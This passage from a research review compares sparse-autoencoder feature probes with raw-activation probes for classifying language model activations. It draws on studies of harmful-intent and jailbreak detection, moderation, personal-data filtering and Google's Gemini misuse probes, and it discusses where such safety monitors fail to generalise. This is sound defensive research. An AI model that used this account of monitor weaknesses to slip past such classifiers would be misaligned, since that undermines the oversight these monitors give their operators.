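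The researchers accept part of this. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution, and Kantamneni and colleagues list a similar doubt among their limitations. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied to Marks that he had changed his mind because of all the evidence together. He also argued that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted slightly worse features, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

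Synthetic data can help here because the right concepts are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features reached a mean F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1.0 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Every target was a true feature, so this shortfall must come from the SAE and not from the idea of classifying by concepts. The benchmark did not test these probes on shifted data, so it doesn't answer Marks's point about generalisation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations come closer to answering it, because they tested new combinations of concepts, and the true dictionary beat a linear probe on them.

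Marks also described an experiment he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. In a similar pruning test by Kantamneni and colleagues, o1 made the choices instead of a person, and pruning recovered only a little of the lost performance. Better judgement would not have helped much with the French sentences, because the one feature that clearly matched the concept did not respond to the French phrase.

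## Where have features won, and why do the studies disagree?

Features have won most clearly in studies from OpenAI and Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. OpenAI's result depends heavily on its baseline, a raw probe that used only the last token. Goodfire's result is harder to attribute to a weak baseline, because its SAE probes also beat attention probes, but its task was unusual and its main classifiers were not linear.

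### Moderation and hallucination at OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing tested GPT-4o on four tasks. Two were detecting harassment and detecting violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. The other two were judging whether GPT-4o's own answers to obscure factual questions were correct and whether a film review was positive. Their SAE had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on an average token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat, with no data chosen specifically for the four tasks.

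The SAE probe max-pooled the features over the passage and used the 1,000 that differed most between the two classes. It generally beat a probe on the last token's raw activations, but did worse on sentiment with few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token of a review carries most of the sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise. Consistent with this, features from the last token alone did better on that task than max-pooled features.

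The moderation test sets were small. The harassment set had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, and at that size an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of nearly 0.02. Scoring two methods on the same passages reduces the error on the difference between them, but narrow wins on these tasks still deserve some caution.

The most data-efficient method used raw activations instead of features. Tillman and Mossing added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and trained a probe on the raw activations at the last token of the new prompt. With plenty of training data, this "prompted probing" and the SAE probe did about equally well. Prompted probing takes more computation, though, because the model has to process the conversation a second time.

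They also trained classifiers on one kind of passage and tested them on another, moving from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of the four tests, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar data than raw last-token probes that had matched them on familiar data. Both of those tests moved from English to other languages. Prompted probing matched or beat the raw probe in all four tests.

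Tillman and Mossing did not use an attention probe as a baseline, although they knew that Kantamneni and colleagues had found benefits from attention probes. Their recommendation to use SAE probes when a second pass would take too much compute is therefore based on a comparison with a fairly weak alternative. They also mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks, although it had more training data.

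### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The filter had to work on real messages, but for privacy reasons the team could train it only on messages written by a language model.

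A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed each message alongside the main agent. The classifiers labelled every token using either the small model's raw activations or 32,768 SAE features. When the test data changed from synthetic to real messages, SAE probes lost the least recall and raw-activation probes lost much more. Attention probes fell in between, even after the team tried many settings and several variants. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

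Goodfire's post shows the gap between SAE probes and raw probes in charts but doesn't state it as a number. It does report scores of 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. That difference shows that the model's activations contain information missing from its prompted answers, but a raw probe can use that information too.

Goodfire's result may also depend on the type of classifier. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and kept the best for each input, which was a random forest for features and XGBoost for raw activations. Both are collections of decision trees, which suit features much better than raw coordinates, as Anthropic had already found with small trees. XGBoost may still have been the best classifier for raw activations on synthetic data, but a linear probe that scored slightly lower there could have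 transferred better to the real messages. The post doesn't report how one did on them.

One of the attention probes also took SAE features as input, and it too did worse than the random forest on SAE features. So the choice of input can't explain all of the random forest's advantage.

SAE probes did not beat probes on raw activations when tested on English-only data from the training distribution. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and beat it under a looser standard. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that a team can add a new category without retraining a whole model, which is reasonable but also applies to raw probes.

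### Baselines and scattered evidence

Words that indicate harassment or violence can appear anywhere in a long passage, so much of OpenAI's gain probably came from reading more than the last token. Max-pooling greatly improved the SAE probes on these tasks. Prompted probing achieved a similar gain without SAE features, presumably because the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. Combining the two on harassment brought no substantial further gain, which would be expected if both solve the same problem, although the scores may also have been close to the best possible on that dataset.

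Another of Tillman and Mossing's results points the same way. They skipped the SAE's activation function, the step that sets most features to zero, and max-pooled the values that go into it. The classifier did about as well as before. Its score then has the form

score = b₀ + Σᵢ uᵢ · maxₜ(Wᵢ·hₜ + cᵢ)

where hₜ is the raw activation at token t, Wᵢ and cᵢ belong to feature i in the encoder, and uᵢ is the weight that the classifier learns. Each term looks for the token that best matches one direction. The SAE supplies a thousand useful directions without labels, but a raw probe could learn its own directions and take the same maxima. A last-token probe can't do this at all, so comparing it with max-pooled features changes the input and the form of the classifier at once.

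Gallifant, Chen and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat classifiers trained on raw activations from Google's Gemma models. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the baselines in that study also used only the last token.

Scattered evidence does not explain Goodfire's result, because its classifiers labelled each token separately and had no need to pool.

A study's method can also put SAE features at a disadvantage. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to predict whether an AI agent was about to need a tool, such as a search or a calculator. They averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens, then passed the average through a public SAE. Suppose a feature equals ReLU(x − 1), and x is 10 on one token and 0 on the other 31. The feature is 9 on that one token, but 0 when computed from the average, where x is about 0.31. A linear probe on raw activations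 doesn't lose the signal this way.

With Gemma 3 27B, raw probes were right 81.0% of the time on held-out data and SAE probes 71.4%. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 81.8% and 75.3%. Some of that gap may come from the averaging. Tatsat and Shater, who work at the bank Barclays, still prefer features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of SAE

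Features might be better at some kinds of generalisation than others. The results so far don't sort themselves that neatly:

| Study | Change from training to test data | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Synthetic prompts to translated and encoded ones | Features |
| Bricken and colleagues | Synthetic prompts to the "human" set | Raw, slightly, on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Translations, changed names, harder versions | Raw, often |
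| Smith and colleagues | New jailbreaks and new innocent tasks | Raw |
| Tillman and Mossing | English to other languages | Raw |
| Tillman and Mossing | Between single messages and conversations | Little difference |
| Goodfire | Synthetic messages to real ones | Features |
| Tatsat and Shater | One tool-use dataset to another | Raw in three of four comparisons |

Studies that favor features and studies that don't both include changes of language and moves away from synthetic data. Heindrich and colleagues studied whether SAE features track if a question can be answered, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite their work as evidence that SAEs often fail to find concepts that carry over between domains.

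The SAE's training data may matter more than the kind of shift. Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire trained their own SAEs, while Kantamneni and colleagues and Tatsat and Shater used public ones. Goodfire included Japanese text because its task required it, and an SAE can help with Japanese addresses only if it has learned features that respond to them. But suitable training data isn't always enough. Smith and colleagues closed only about half of their gap by fine-tuning on chat data, and OpenAI's SAE, trained on far more text than most, still did worse outside English.

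Goodfire suggests that its smaller dictionary may have helped. It had eight features for each coordinate of the activations, whereas earlier studies mostly used 32. A large dictionary is more likely to split a concept into narrow features, and a small training set may not contain examples of them all. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that an SAE with 262,000 features was worse for detecting spam than one with 16,000. However, the larger SAE also had fewer features active per token (259 versus 408), which could equally explain the result. Features also won with large dictionaries elsewhere, with a million features at Anthropic and half a million at OpenAI.

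Independent work by Tyagi and Heimersheim gives some support to the idea that features cope well with synthetic training data. They had GPT-4o mini write extra spam emails based on one to ten real ones. SAE probes kept improving on real emails even when the synthetic ones had expanded the set of spam examples to 10 or 20 times its original size. The benefit for linear probes tapered off, and a simple method that compares each email with the average of each class got much worse. One possible explanation is that SAE probes picked up less of GPT-4o mini's style. Very large amounts of synthetic data did not reliably help on spam text messages, which differ from the training emails.

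Goodfire also found that SAE probes were generally more robust than probes on raw activations when it corrupted some of the training labels, including in English. Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain in their test with wrong labels. They used logistic regression, while nearly all of Goodfire's tests with wrong labels used random forests, so the two results may not conflict.

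### Does the SAE learn the concept?

Smith and colleagues doubted whether harmful intent is a simple function of a few features, and they pointed out that spurious patterns can have features too. They also thought that the SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all.

How many features a concept needs probably varies by task. With all the training data, Tillman and Mossing could detect harassment about as well with 10 features as with many more, so at least some moderation categories need only a few. Using too few features can't have been the only problem in DeepMind's study, because even a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction did worse on new prompts than a probe on the raw activations.

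Better evidence that SAEs learn concepts badly comes from artificial activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and some features can be active only when a more general one is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

The benchmark's F1 scores, 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE, measure somewhat different things. The probes were trained on labels, whereas for the SAE, the benchmark matched each learned feature to the true feature it most resembled and counted any value above zero as a detection. A classifier trained on several SAE features could correct some of the errors and score above 0.88. Still, the result shows that a single SAE feature is an imperfect detector even when the concept is one direction. The design that produced the best features was rather poor at reconstructing the activations, and the SAEs that were best at it had poor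 features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that SAEs are most likely to miss rare concepts. When some true features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. TopK did best, with 43%. Monitors are usually meant to detect something rare, and Anthropic had found few features specific to bioweapons until it added text on the subject.

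The paper also used real activations from Gemma and Llama models to test SAEs that had some weights fixed at random values or feature directions kept close to random starting points. These constrained SAEs scored 0.69 on a standard test of classification with a few features, and normal ones scored 0.72. So a good classification score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts, because a large set of sparse, partly random measurements can also be a useful input. The limit on feature directions was loose, though, since one version only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector.

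Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part of the SAE fails. In simulations, they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its fast encoder with a slow optimisation for each input. This barely helped, so the main fault lay in the dictionary's directions. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, raw probes averaged 95.62% accuracy and SAE features 94.63%. A dictionary learned by the classical method, with the slow optimisation, reached 95.79% and beat the raw probe on six of the eight datasets. The margin is tiny and the test data resembled the training data, but the result suggests that better dictionaries could close the gap.

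*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports much larger losses. AUROC fell from 0.949 with raw activations to 0.712 with features on Gemma 2 2B, and from 1.000 to 0.949 on Llama 3.3 70B. Rahman argues that SAEs discard directions that carry little variance but separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. That is plausible, but the setup may well be faulty, which makes the size of these losses hard to trust. On Llama 3.1 8B the features scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and a trained classifier should do better than that if its input has any useful signal.

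Spurious patterns do get their own features, as the academic-formatting feature at Anthropic and the question-mark feature at DeepMind show. A related problem affects raw probes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic regressions on raw activations to recognise whether Gemma 2 9B would answer "true" or "false". Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the strength of the regularisation penalty. But of the 30 SAE features that mattered most to the probe, only about four were the same under the strongest penalty as with no penalty. Many directions fit an easy training set, and the training score doesn't show which of them will work on new data. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about generalisation partly because they used different penalties.

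### What Google and Anthropic use

Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares prompted language models with classifiers trained on raw activations, including linear probes, small neural networks, attention probes and several new designs. None of the classifiers uses SAE features.

It mainly addresses long inputs. An attention probe can miss a short harmful passage in a long document because it averages over tokens. One of the new designs, MultiMax, passes each token's activation through a small neural network, takes the highest score over all tokens for each of several learned directions, and adds up the results. This resembles the formula for max-pooled features above, except that MultiMax learns its directions from labelled examples. Another design averages over windows of ten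 tokens and keeps the highest average. When Google sent the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone.

The paper also tests a method by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), which trains a linear probe on raw activations, smooths its scores across tokens and takes the highest smoothed score. It cites that work and a 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues as evidence that probes take little compute and are a promising way to detect misuse and jailbreaks.

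Google's choice of raw probes is not independent evidence about features, because four researchers, including Neel Nanda, worked on both the paper and the earlier DeepMind study in which features did worse.
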